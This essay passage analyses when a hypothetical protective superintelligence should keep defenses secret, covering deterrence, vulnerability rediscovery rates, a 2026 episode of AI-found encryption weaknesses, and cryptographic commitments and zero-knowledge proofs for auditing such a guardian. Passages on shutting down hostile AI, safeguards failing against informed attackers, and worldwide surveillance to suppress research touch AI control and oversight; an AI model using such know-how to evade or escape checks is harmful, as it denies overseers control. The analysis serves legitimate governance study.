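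A variant of the two-site game shows the value of hiding a weakness. Suppose the sites are two laboratories that look identical, but one has a broken lock, and the attacker doesn't know which. He gains 10 by attacking that laboratory when it is unguarded, and 4 by attacking the other when it is unguarded. If the guardian published the odds for each laboratory by name, he would see that it guarded one of them five days out of seven, infer that this one had the broken lock, and gain 2.86 on average. If the guardian instead secretly kept its guard at the weaker laboratory, he would have to guess, and would meet the guard half the time and gain 4 the other half, for an average of 2.

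The guardian could even announce that it always guards the weaker laboratory, as long as it didn't say which one. Once someone had fixed the lock, the secret would no longer be useful, and the guardian could publish it.

### Why deterrence needs disclosure

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The Soviets haven't told the Americans. The machine would have been an excellent deterrent if they had known about it, but it has no effect on the deranged general who orders an attack.

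Brendan Green and Austin Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film *Dr. Strangelove* to explain a problem with real weapons. A country can show off its tanks because they still work after the enemy learns about them, but other capabilities fail once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

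The owner of such a capability can't deter anyone while hiding it, but risks losing it by proving that it exists. Claiming to have it may not help, because the enemy has good reason to suspect a bluff. Green and Long suggest asking whether the capability is unique and whether the enemy could easily counter it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of Soviet military radio to show that the Soviet government was lying about it. This revealed that the United States could listen to Soviet air defenses, but it had other sources, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their whole communication system. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it or if an enemy may be unable to counter it.

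Suppose a guardian has found a flaw that lets it shut down a hostile AI. If this is its only such method and the AI could repair the flaw in a minute, the guardian should keep the flaw secret. If it has 20 methods, it could demonstrate one in public and say truthfully that it has more. It would lose the method it demonstrated, but might discourage people from building a hostile AI.

A protective superintelligence could also show what it can do without showing how. James Holmes (2020) recommends this to navies in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. A navy can prove that its missiles hit ships at a great distance while hiding the technical data an enemy would need to stop them. Holmes borrows Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the enemy's belief in both. If the enemy has no such belief, there is no deterrence, however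 great the capability and will. A weak guardian that everyone feared could therefore deter more attacks than a strong one nobody had heard of, at least until an attack exposed its weakness.

Holmes adds a purely military objection to extreme secrecy. If people can't practice with a secret weapon under realistic conditions, it may perform badly or fail when they need it. An emergency system for shutting down hostile AI would be especially hard to rehearse in secret, because it would involve computers all over the world.

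Threats of punishment would not stop the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. But a fanatic who is willing to die for his cause may not be willing to die in an attack he expects to fail. Publishing a strong record of catching attackers could discourage even him, while a hidden record would not. States have more to lose, so a credible guardian should deter them more easily.

### The argument from strength

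Secrecy helps an attacker's target most when the attacker could exploit what he would otherwise learn. This suggests an argument against concealment:

1. Knowing how a defense works helps an attacker only if he can use the knowledge to get past it.
2. The further a guardian outmatches its attackers, the less often they can do this.
3. Therefore a stronger guardian needs less secrecy.

Hall and colleagues point out that a perfectly secure system would be equally secure whether or not its owner disclosed the design. No guardian would be perfect, so the question is how quickly the need for secrecy declines as the guardian gets stronger.

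Lohn gives an example in which 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Breaking a layer takes 20 attempts on average, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of catching the attacker at each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 layers undetected is less than 5 percent.

Now suppose that publishing the design let attackers break each layer in 10 attempts on average. With 15 layers, somebody would almost certainly get through. This supports concealment, because a fairly small advantage for each attacker would ruin the defense. But with 32 such layers, the risk would fall below 5 percent again. Publishing would therefore be safe enough for a guardian that could easily build 17 more layers, but not for one that could barely build 15.

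This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If one AI runs all 32, a single flaw in it might disable them together, and adding more layers would not help. A strong guardian would therefore need some variety in its defenses, such as locks and human guards that keep working if the AI fails.

The guardian would also have to know how well it could withstand attacks. Safeguards on AI models have often looked reliable against familiar attacks and then failed against people who had studied how they worked. If a guardian has withstood only attackers who didn't know its design, it has little evidence that it could withstand informed ones. Its builders should therefore invite experts to attack it with full knowledge of the design before they rely on it. They could do this without making the design public.

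The argument is weaker if the guardian has a near-equal rival, such as another superintelligence, because small differences in speed can matter a great deal between close competitors. In another of Lohn's models, an attack gets past all *n* layers with probability *e*^(−*sn*), where *s* measures how quickly the defender detects attackers compared with how quickly they break through. With 20 layers and *s* equal to 1, an attack succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. If the attacker becomes twice as fast, *s* falls to 0.5 and an attack succeeds about 45 times in a million, or 22,000 times as often. In this model, a rival that could halve its attack time by reading the guardian's design would gain the same advantage.

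However, a near-equal rival is also the attacker most likely to steal the design or work it out. Swire advises defenders to assume that a determined and competent enemy knows every flaw they know about. Long-term secrecy about methods may therefore be most useful against attackers of middling ability, who could exploit a weakness but couldn't find it themselves. Weaker attackers could do little with the information, and the strongest might get it anyway.

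A rival's intelligence, however, doesn't help it predict a fair random draw. In the game with two sites, a superintelligent attacker gains 2.86 on average, the same as a fairly bright human would. A guardian could therefore publish the odds, even to a rival as capable as itself, as long as it kept its draws secret.

The other hard case is a catastrophe that can happen only once. Hidden defenses work best against a first attack, and in this case the first successful attack could end civilization. A guardian's strength reduces the value of secrecy here but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an open guardian leaves a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, and secrecy would reduce this to one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, secrecy would save 7,200 lives on average, not counting future generations.

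But at such low levels of risk, secrecy could easily do more harm than good. If hiding the guardian's design added even a one-in-a-million chance that nobody would notice a fatal fault in it, humanity would be safer with an open design.

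## How long dangerous knowledge can be kept secret

A guardian that hides a weakness must keep it secret until somebody repairs it. A week is enough if a DNA supplier can fix its screening software in that time, but a weakness that nobody can ever repair has to stay secret forever.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe contrast software flaws with biological threats in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch and send it to every customer. Publishing a way to make a virus deadlier may help attackers long before it helps anyone else, because there is no such patch for the human body. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against copying the disclosure habits of computer security without asking whether anyone could fix the weaknesses they reveal.

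| Danger | Repair | How long the secret must last |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in a DNA supplier's screening software | The supplier installs an update | About a week |
| A new virus with no vaccine | Researchers develop a vaccine and distribute it | Perhaps a year or more |
| A weakness in the encryption that protects websites | Everyone moves to another method | Several years |
| Encrypted messages that a spy agency has already recorded | None | Until the contents no longer matter |
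| A bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | None | Forever |

For the software gap, secrecy only buys time. For the homemade bomb, secrecy is the defense.

### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Even a guardian that never leaks a secret can lose it, because somebody else may make the same discovery. The best estimates of how often this happens come from software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 flaws unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of a collection of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other popular software and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent.

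If the chance of rediscovery is *r* each year, a secret survives *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time until that probability falls to 50 percent, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years, or about 12 years when *r* is 5.7 percent and about 3 years when *r* is 20 percent.

Those rates cover discovery by anyone in the outside world, and AI could add many capable searchers. Suppose ten independent teams each have a 20 percent chance of finding the secret in a given year. The chance that all ten fail that year is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, and the secret's half-life falls to less than four months.

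| Chance of rediscovery | Survives one month | One year | Five years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent a year | 99.5% | 94% | 75% | 5% |
| 20 percent a year | 98% | 80% | 33% | 1 in 70,000 |
| Ten teams, 20 percent a year each | 83% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 | Practically zero |

A guardian that needs a month can probably have it. A guardian that needs 50 years will probably fail even at the lowest rate.

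Both estimates date from before 2025, when people still did nearly all the searching for flaws. They may have been too low even then, because attackers who find a flaw usually keep quiet about it, and researchers can count only the discoveries they hear about.

The result for ten teams depends heavily on the assumption that they are independent. If all ten use the same AI model, they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model can find the secret at all. Then there is an 80 percent chance that no team using it will find the secret, whether there are ten teams or ten thousand. But the next model gives all of them another chance. A guardian should therefore pay more attention to how often better models come out than to how many people use the current one.

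### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Keeping flaws secret briefly is enough only if they are repaired quickly, and so far AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent therefore had a recorded fix. These figures don't show how long a typical repair takes, since many of the reports may have been recent.

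If maintainers left all 4,866 flaws unpatched for a year, other people would rediscover about 280 of them at RAND's rate, or about 970 at a rate of 20 percent a year.

A guardian might find millions of flaws and write a fix for each. Somebody would still have to test and install the fixes, including on hospital equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. The guardian could make the best use of limited repair time by starting with serious flaws that weaker AI systems could also find, because those flaws will stay secret for the shortest time.

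### How long military secrets have lasted

Nuclear weapons are a good historical test of secrecy as a defense, since nobody can repair a city's vulnerability to an atomic bomb.

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. Three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience took part. They worked from published sources. To test something, they described the experiment on paper, and the laboratory's experts told them what would have happened. They chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, over the fairly simple design of the Hiroshima bomb because implosion was a harder problem. They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the experts judged their design credible.

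A real attacker would have had no experts to answer his questions, and would have needed laboratories and explosives to get the same answers. Even so, secrecy about what the Manhattan Project had taken years to work out gave little protection against three beginners who knew that a bomb was possible.

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, met under the physicist Frederick Seitz to consider technical secrecy. Its members thought that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for as long as five years, and that one year was often a more reasonable assumption, because other countries would discover it independently or steal it. They also thought the government could classify perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information. These figures were informed opinions, not measurements.

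The hydrogen bomb should have been easier to keep secret, because the idea behind it is less obvious. American scientists found a workable design in 1951. By 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs. In 1979 the US government learned that *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, was about to explain the design in an article by journalist Howard Morland. Morland had read published material, toured weapons plants and talked to people who worked on the bomb, but he had never had access to classified documents.

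A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article in March. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but that wrongly letting it publish might contribute to nuclear annihilation. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained similar information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. By suing, the government had also publicly signaled that Morland was on the right track, since it probably would not have gone to court if his article had been wrong and harmless.

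Control of nuclear materials has lasted much longer than control of weapon designs. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are still hard to make, and the factories that make them are hard to hide, which helps explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

Mathematical secrets, which involve no materials, have lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British spy agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented it again in 1977 and named it RSA after themselves. But IBM's engineers had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish the same method until around 1990. The IBM secret probably lasted longer partly because few people outside governments studied ciphers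 in the 1970s. An AI company can now assign thousands of AI agents to a neglected subject in an afternoon.

Leaks have become more likely too. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that spy agencies used to plan for secrets to last 25 or 50 years but should now expect many to come out within a few years. Digital files are easy to copy in bulk, and some of the agencies' technical staff believe strongly in openness. Swire advised agencies to consider, before an operation, how it would look on the front page of a newspaper. A guardian might need few human employees, so fewer people could leak its secrets, but people could still notice its actions and work out the reasons for them.

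### What secrecy costs other researchers

Some secrecy programs have worked for a few years. During the Second World War, the US patent office put about 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, which prohibited the inventors from disclosing their inventions or applying for patents abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

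*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) finds that secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. But the orders also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made it harder for companies to turn the hidden inventions into products. An engineer who doesn't know that somebody has solved a problem may spend a year solving it again, or give up and work on something else.

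Wartime secrecy lasted only a few years, so researchers could catch up afterwards. If a guardian kept a discovery secret forever, nobody would build on it. The loss would also be hard to notice, because people wouldn't know about a medicine that was never invented.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

In late 2026, governments and AI companies had to decide how to handle a dangerous discovery that AI had made about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

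*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies told the US government, in private conversations under way since the summer, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

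The NSA asked AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to pause their cryptography research, partly out of fear that China might steal it. According to a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, published in the Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic paused in October and Google's research had nearly stopped by November. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites the New York Times as reporting that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would work closely with it. The Reuters sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei is less sure.

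The secret lasted for months, until rumors spread in November. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) traces many of them to a misreading of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had said that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on important discoveries. On November 30, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption. Chen worried that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

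On the same day, Anthropic published separate results about lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, after first showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. The results describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that they weaken the mathematics behind two standards only slightly. So Anthropic published an attack that nobody could carry out, while it and OpenAI withheld findings about encryption in use.

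The official warning came on December 2 and named no algorithm. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to the new "post-quantum" standards, and listed older methods to look for and remove. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency did not call any of these methods broken, and that none had been approved for national security systems.

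The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He had heard about it through classified channels and would not say which algorithms it affected. He did not expect ordinary criminals to be able to use it.

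In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

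A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography. The agency might get a "first look" at any important findings, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

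The separate discoveries are the best evidence so far that AI shortens the time this kind of secret can be kept. Two companies found weaknesses within what both call "recent months", and a third was moving in the same direction. But neither company has said whether they found the same weakness. They also build similar models and hire from the same small group of researchers, so the discoveries may be less independent than they look. However, a rival company or government could build a similar model too.

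### What outsiders worked out

The warning led people to guess which encryption method was vulnerable. The most popular guess, which emerged within hours, was Valsorda's suspicion of 256-bit elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) based it on the list of methods to remove. The list included all elliptic curves except two large ones, but not RSA, the other main kind of older web encryption. The NSA would also accept the larger curves and RSA as temporary measures. Valsorda thought the attack would work on ordinary computers, because the agency had mentioned no advance in building quantum ones.

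Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. A computer starts with a fixed point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times, using a special kind of addition. It can publish the resulting point, because working backward to the secret number takes an enormous amount of computing. For an *N*-bit curve, the best publicly known general attack takes about 2^(*N*/2) steps. For a 256-bit curve, that is about 2^128 steps, or 128 "bits of security".

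By December 5 there was a rumor that a new attack could break an *N*-bit curve in only about 2^(*N*/3) steps (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*). That would reduce a 256-bit curve to about 85 bits of security, making it roughly seven trillion times easier to break. Cook estimates that an attack might still cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of ten. If so, a government might pay to break one valuable key, but a thief would not do it to empty an ordinary bank account. A 384-bit curve would keep 128 bits of security, as much as people thought a 256-bit curve had.

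Others doubted that the list revealed so much. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi noted that the agency had dropped the most common 256-bit curve, P-256, from its recommendations a decade earlier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London offered three explanations: a new attack for ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or an advance in correcting quantum computers' errors. Postlethwaite saw no public evidence that favored any of them.

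But int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects several later hints, including a remark by the security expert Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected. Google's Chrome team also announced that from March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites.

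These guesses could be wrong, but their rapid convergence illustrates why it is generally hard to keep a weakness secret when many people have to repair it. Defenders need to know what to replace, and attackers can learn where to look from the same instructions. The government could have hidden its reasons better by telling everyone to replace all older encryption at once, including RSA, but this would have wasted effort on systems that could safely wait.

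The attackers learned that searching for a method would probably be worth the money, though they did not get the method itself, which may be most of what they need. A government that had hesitated to spend $50 million looking for an attack that might not exist now has a better reason to spend it.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA found the weakness before it dropped the 256-bit curves in 2015, used it for spying, and had to warn the public once AI could find it too. If so, the secret survived at least 11 years of work by human mathematicians and ended soon after AI became good at mathematics. This is speculation, and Garrett's point offers a more ordinary reason for the NSA's choice in 2015. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information know whether the agency found the weakness before AI did.

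### The case for withholding the details

People can protect their systems by switching to the post-quantum standards, but the switch is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for the most important systems is the end of 2030. An American executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable government systems, and 2035 for the rest. Publishing the attack now would give it to attackers years before most defenders were ready.

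Suppose a secret method has a 20 percent chance of being rediscovered each year. Starting in December 2026, it would have about an 88 percent chance of staying secret until the middle of 2027, 41 percent until the end of 2030, and 13 percent until the end of 2035. Withholding the method therefore gives good protection to those who move quickly but very little to those who wait for the last deadline.

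The NSA has warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to read later. If someone recorded a diplomat's messages in 2024, switching to better encryption in 2027 will not protect them. Those messages will stay private only as long as the method of breaking the old encryption stays secret.

On a podcast quoted by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and described encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thinks the government should decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when." An AI company can't easily judge which foreign governments are close to the same discovery, but an intelligence agency may know.

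Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting until the facts are clear. A mathematical breakthrough doesn't always lead to a practical attack, and people who hear about it too early may panic over nothing.

### What the critics say

Critics object mainly to the vagueness of the warning, the NSA's role and the pause in research. Few want the companies to publish the attack immediately.

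Soghoian objects to the experts' silence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking on its behalf.

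The NSA's role is awkward because the agency both breaks and protects codes. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes two occasions when the government's interest in reading messages damaged security or trust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Disclosures in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, and NIST then withdrew the standard. Under the "first look" proposal, the NSA would learn of weaknesses before the people who rely on the encryption did, and might be tempted to exploit some of those weaknesses.

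Earlier attempts to control cryptography also produced absurd results. int08h describes how Phil Karn, an American engineer, could freely export a book containing encryption programs in the 1990s but needed a license to export the same programs on a floppy disk. Foreigners could type the programs in from the book. Mathematical ideas are even harder to control than code, because a researcher can memorize them and carry them across a border.

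The objection to the pause is that defenders need the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. If the whole world moves to lattice-based encryption while American companies bar their best AI from working on lattice problems, a foreign government may be the first to find any flaw in the new standards. OpenAI's restrictions did include lattice problems, according to the report that int08h quotes.

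Anthropic and OpenAI accept much of this argument. In their statement, they cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and add that American companies are not the only ones doing research. According to Reuters, they had nevertheless paused their own work. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts oppose the proposed controls because the controls would harm national security.

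Withholding the method is reasonable, at least for a year or two, because defenders can replace weak encryption without knowing how to attack it. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is much weaker. A bank needs the names to choose which of its 3,000 systems to replace first, and a foreign spy agency could read Valsorda's analysis on the day of the warning. A long pause in research is the hardest to defend, because it slows only the companies that report weaknesses to the government.

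### Stopping everyone else's research

A guardian could try to prevent rediscovery by stopping everyone else from looking for the secret. The NSA can make requests of a few American companies, but a superintelligence with worldwide surveillance might be able to prevent nearly all dangerous research.

The guardian would have to be extremely thorough in preventing rediscovery. For a 90 percent chance of keeping a secret for 50 years, it must hold the chance of rediscovery below about 0.2 percent a year. A single team with a 20 percent chance of success each year exceeds that limit by a factor of 100. If there are ten such teams, the guardian must prevent more than 99.9 percent of their combined progress every year, even as better AI makes the search easier.

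To keep dangerous knowledge secret, a protective superintelligence would also have to recognize the research that leads to it. Under the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, inspectors could have looked for uranium mines, but a mathematician needs only a computer or a pencil and may not know where her work is leading. For example, a proof about prime numbers could contain the idea for an attack on encryption. To catch such cases, the superintelligence would have to read everyone's unfinished work and understand its consequences before the author did.

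The ban would therefore extend to neighboring subjects. OpenAI's list included Boolean satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values can make a logical formula true. Engineers use programs that solve it to check computer chip designs. A guardian that prohibited progress on it would protect some encryption but also make reliable computers harder to build. Gross's wartime inventors lost a few years in this way, but the loss from a permanent ban would keep growing.

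People would need to know roughly what the ban covered in order to obey it, and that knowledge would help anyone who intended to break it. If the guardian were the only one allowed to test the world's encryption, no one else could find a weakness that it had missed or kept secret.

A milder policy would let research continue but require people to report dangerous results to the guardian before publishing them. This resembles the NSA's "first look", except that the guardian could be required to fix the flaws it learned about. Reports from several teams would also show how long secrets were lasting. If three laboratories reported the same flaw in one month, the guardian would know it had very little time left to fix it. But the policy would not work on a government that kept its discoveries to itself.

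The guardian could also measure a secret's likely lifetime directly by repeating the Nth Country Experiment with AI. It could give 20 separate copies of the best publicly available model a general description of the field, without any hint of the secret, and let them work for a month in a sealed data center. If none found it, the guardian could wait and test the next model. If eight did, it should assume that attackers would soon have the secret too, and spend its remaining time on the repair.

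Controlling materials can protect against some dangers that seem to have no fix. A person who knows the genetic sequence of a lethal virus can't easily make it if every DNA supplier refuses the order and nobody else owns a synthesis machine. A guardian could keep the sequence secret for the few years it took to put those controls in place, and after that a leak would be much less dangerous. This would not work for Bostrom's bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, because the materials are in every home. The guardian would have to keep that secret from billions of people indefinitely, or watch all of them closely enough to stop anyone who learned it.

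## Checking a guardian without seeing its secrets

A guardian that kept secrets would still have to convince people that it was following its rules. Cleared overseers could read the secrets and report back, but everyone else would have to trust the overseers. Cryptography can provide evidence that anyone can check.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying problem as a choice between revealing too much and proving nothing. A customer who shows her driver's license to prove she is old enough to buy wine also reveals her name and birthday, but if she doesn't show it, she can't buy the wine.

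An ordinary log of the guardian's actions would not solve the problem, because the guardian could rewrite it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that logs are just files, and that hackers often rewrite them to hide what they did.

### Sealing a rule

A cryptographic commitment lets a guardian fix a text now and reveal it later. It uses a function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

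To seal a rule, the guardian adds a long random number to it and publishes the fingerprint of the two together. It later opens the commitment by publishing the rule and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the one published earlier.

The random number prevents an attacker from finding the rule by guessing. Suppose the rule is "inspect every laboratory that scores above *N*", where *N* is a secret threshold from 1 to 100. Without the random number, an attacker could compute the fingerprints of all 100 versions and see which one the guardian had published. Adding a random 256-bit number would give the attacker up to 2^256 possibilities to try for each version.

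The guardian must publish the fingerprint somewhere it can't edit. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a system that could run on Ethereum, a public record that thousands of computers maintain together. A superintelligence might be able to take over all those computers, so the guardian should also print the fingerprint in newspapers.

A guardian could also cheat by sealing a strict rulebook and a lax one on the same day, then later opening whichever suited it. Only one sealed rulebook should therefore be in force at a time, and the public record should show which one.

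Commitments can also show that a random choice was fair, such as the daily draw of a guardian that has promised to inspect a laboratory on 51 percent of mornings. Publishing the guardian's code would not help much, because, as Kroll and colleagues note, a computer can repeat a random draw until its owner likes the result. The guardian could instead do this:

1. In January it seals a secret number.
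2. Each morning an outside panel rolls dice in public.
3. The guardian computes the fingerprint of its secret number and the dice roll together. If the fingerprint falls in the lowest 51 percent of possible values, it inspects the laboratory.
4. In December it opens the commitment, and anyone can check every morning of the year.

The guardian seals its secret number before anyone rolls the dice, so it can't choose the outcome. The laboratory can't predict an inspection because it doesn't know that number.

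### Proving that an action followed the rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. One method uses a map.

Some maps can be colored with only three colors so that neighboring countries always differ. For a large map, finding such a coloring can be extremely hard. Suppose Alice has found one and wants to convince Bob that she has, without showing it to him.

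1. Alice shuffles the colors at random. For example, every red country becomes blue, every blue one green and every green one red.
2. She seals the color of each country in a separate commitment.
3. Bob picks one border.
4. Alice opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and Bob checks that their colors differ.
5. They repeat this many times, and Alice shuffles the colors again each time.

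If Alice has no valid coloring, at least one border must have the same color on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Bob then has at least a 1 percent chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of getting through 1,000 rounds uncaught is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But Bob learns nothing about her coloring, because Alice shuffles the colors before each round and he sees only two different ones.

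This is useful because a computer can translate many other statements into maps. If a program can quickly check that a secret record obeys a secret rule, a computer can build a map that has a valid coloring only if some record and rule pass the check. Modern methods replace the rounds of questions with one short file that anyone can check.

### A sealed rule over ten years

Suppose a public law lets the guardian stop orders for synthetic DNA that could help someone make a pandemic virus. The guardian has a secret list of 500 dangerous sequences, and its rule is to stop any order that contains one of them.

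1. In March 2030, the guardian publishes a commitment to the list and the rule.
2. In June 2033, it stops an order from a biologist and publishes a commitment to the contents of the order. It privately gives her the random number for this commitment, so she can confirm that the sealed record describes her order.
3. It publishes a proof of the statement "The order sealed in June 2033 contains a sequence on the list sealed in March 2030."
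4. Anyone can check the proof. The biologist learns that something in her order was on the list, but not what. Everyone else learns only that the order broke the rule.
5. In March 2040, the guardian opens the commitment to the list, and the biologist finds out which sequence caused the trouble.

She may also find that the sequence came from a harmless soil bacterium. In that case the proof was valid and the guardian followed its rule, but the rule was bad. The proof could have covered this too only if someone had been able to write "dangerous" as a test a computer could run.

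The proof doesn't show that the guardian treated everyone equally. It might have stopped the biologist's order and let a friend of its operators buy the same sequence. Kroll and colleagues hold that a fair procedure must apply the same rule to every decision. To prove that it did so, the guardian would have to publish a commitment and a proof for every order, including those it allowed.

If the guardian refused to open the list in 2040, everyone would notice. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* describes the same advantage in a similar system for American courts, where a court's refusal to release a sealed record would itself become public. The law would still have to specify what happens after a refusal.

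### What researchers have built

The system for courts comes from *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018). In the United States, an investigator can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a customer's data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often forget to unseal the orders when the seals expire. There is also deliberate abuse. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

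In the system, a judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request and proves that the account it names is the one in the judge's order. The company then does something similar for the data it hands over. Anyone who forged an order couldn't produce a valid proof, because no judge's commitment would match it.

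Linking a request to a particular order might reveal too much, such as which judge approved the order. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of 1,000 recent orders without saying which.

In tests of the system on an ordinary server, making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Each proof was 287 bytes, about the length of two or three sentences. Checking a match with a named order took a few milliseconds, and checking a match with one of 1,000 orders took about a third of a second.

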